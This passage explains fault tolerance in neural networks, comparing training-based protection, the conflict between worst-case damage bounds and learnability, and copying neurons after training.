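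Protection through training needs no extra circuits, but it makes learning harder. Each dropout step updates only the neurons that are on, and dropping neurons at random adds noise to the measured error. Training may also protect only against faults like the ones it includes, and Liu and colleagues note that there are far too many possible fault patterns to cover them all during training. Retraining each chip around its own defects avoids that problem, but it takes time and may require data that is no longer available after deployment.

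There is a more basic conflict between worst-case protection and ease of learning. In the formula for Fep, each layer multiplies the possible damage by K·N·w_m, so flatter activation functions or smaller weights lower the limit on damage. But the same product limits how strongly the output responds to a small change in an early neuron, and training uses that response to adjust the early weights. If the factor is 0.5 per layer, the response shrinks to at most a thousandth of its size over ten layers, and the early layers may learn very slowly. Flatter functions and smaller weights also make it harder to represent a target that changes abruptly. For example, a target that rises from 0 to 1 while the input changes by 0.01 requires a slope of about 100.

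Copying neurons after training avoids this conflict because it leaves the network's function unchanged, so the network needs no retraining. However, it requires more neurons, and under the worst-case bound it helps only against the loss of a fixed number of neurons, not a fixed fraction of them.
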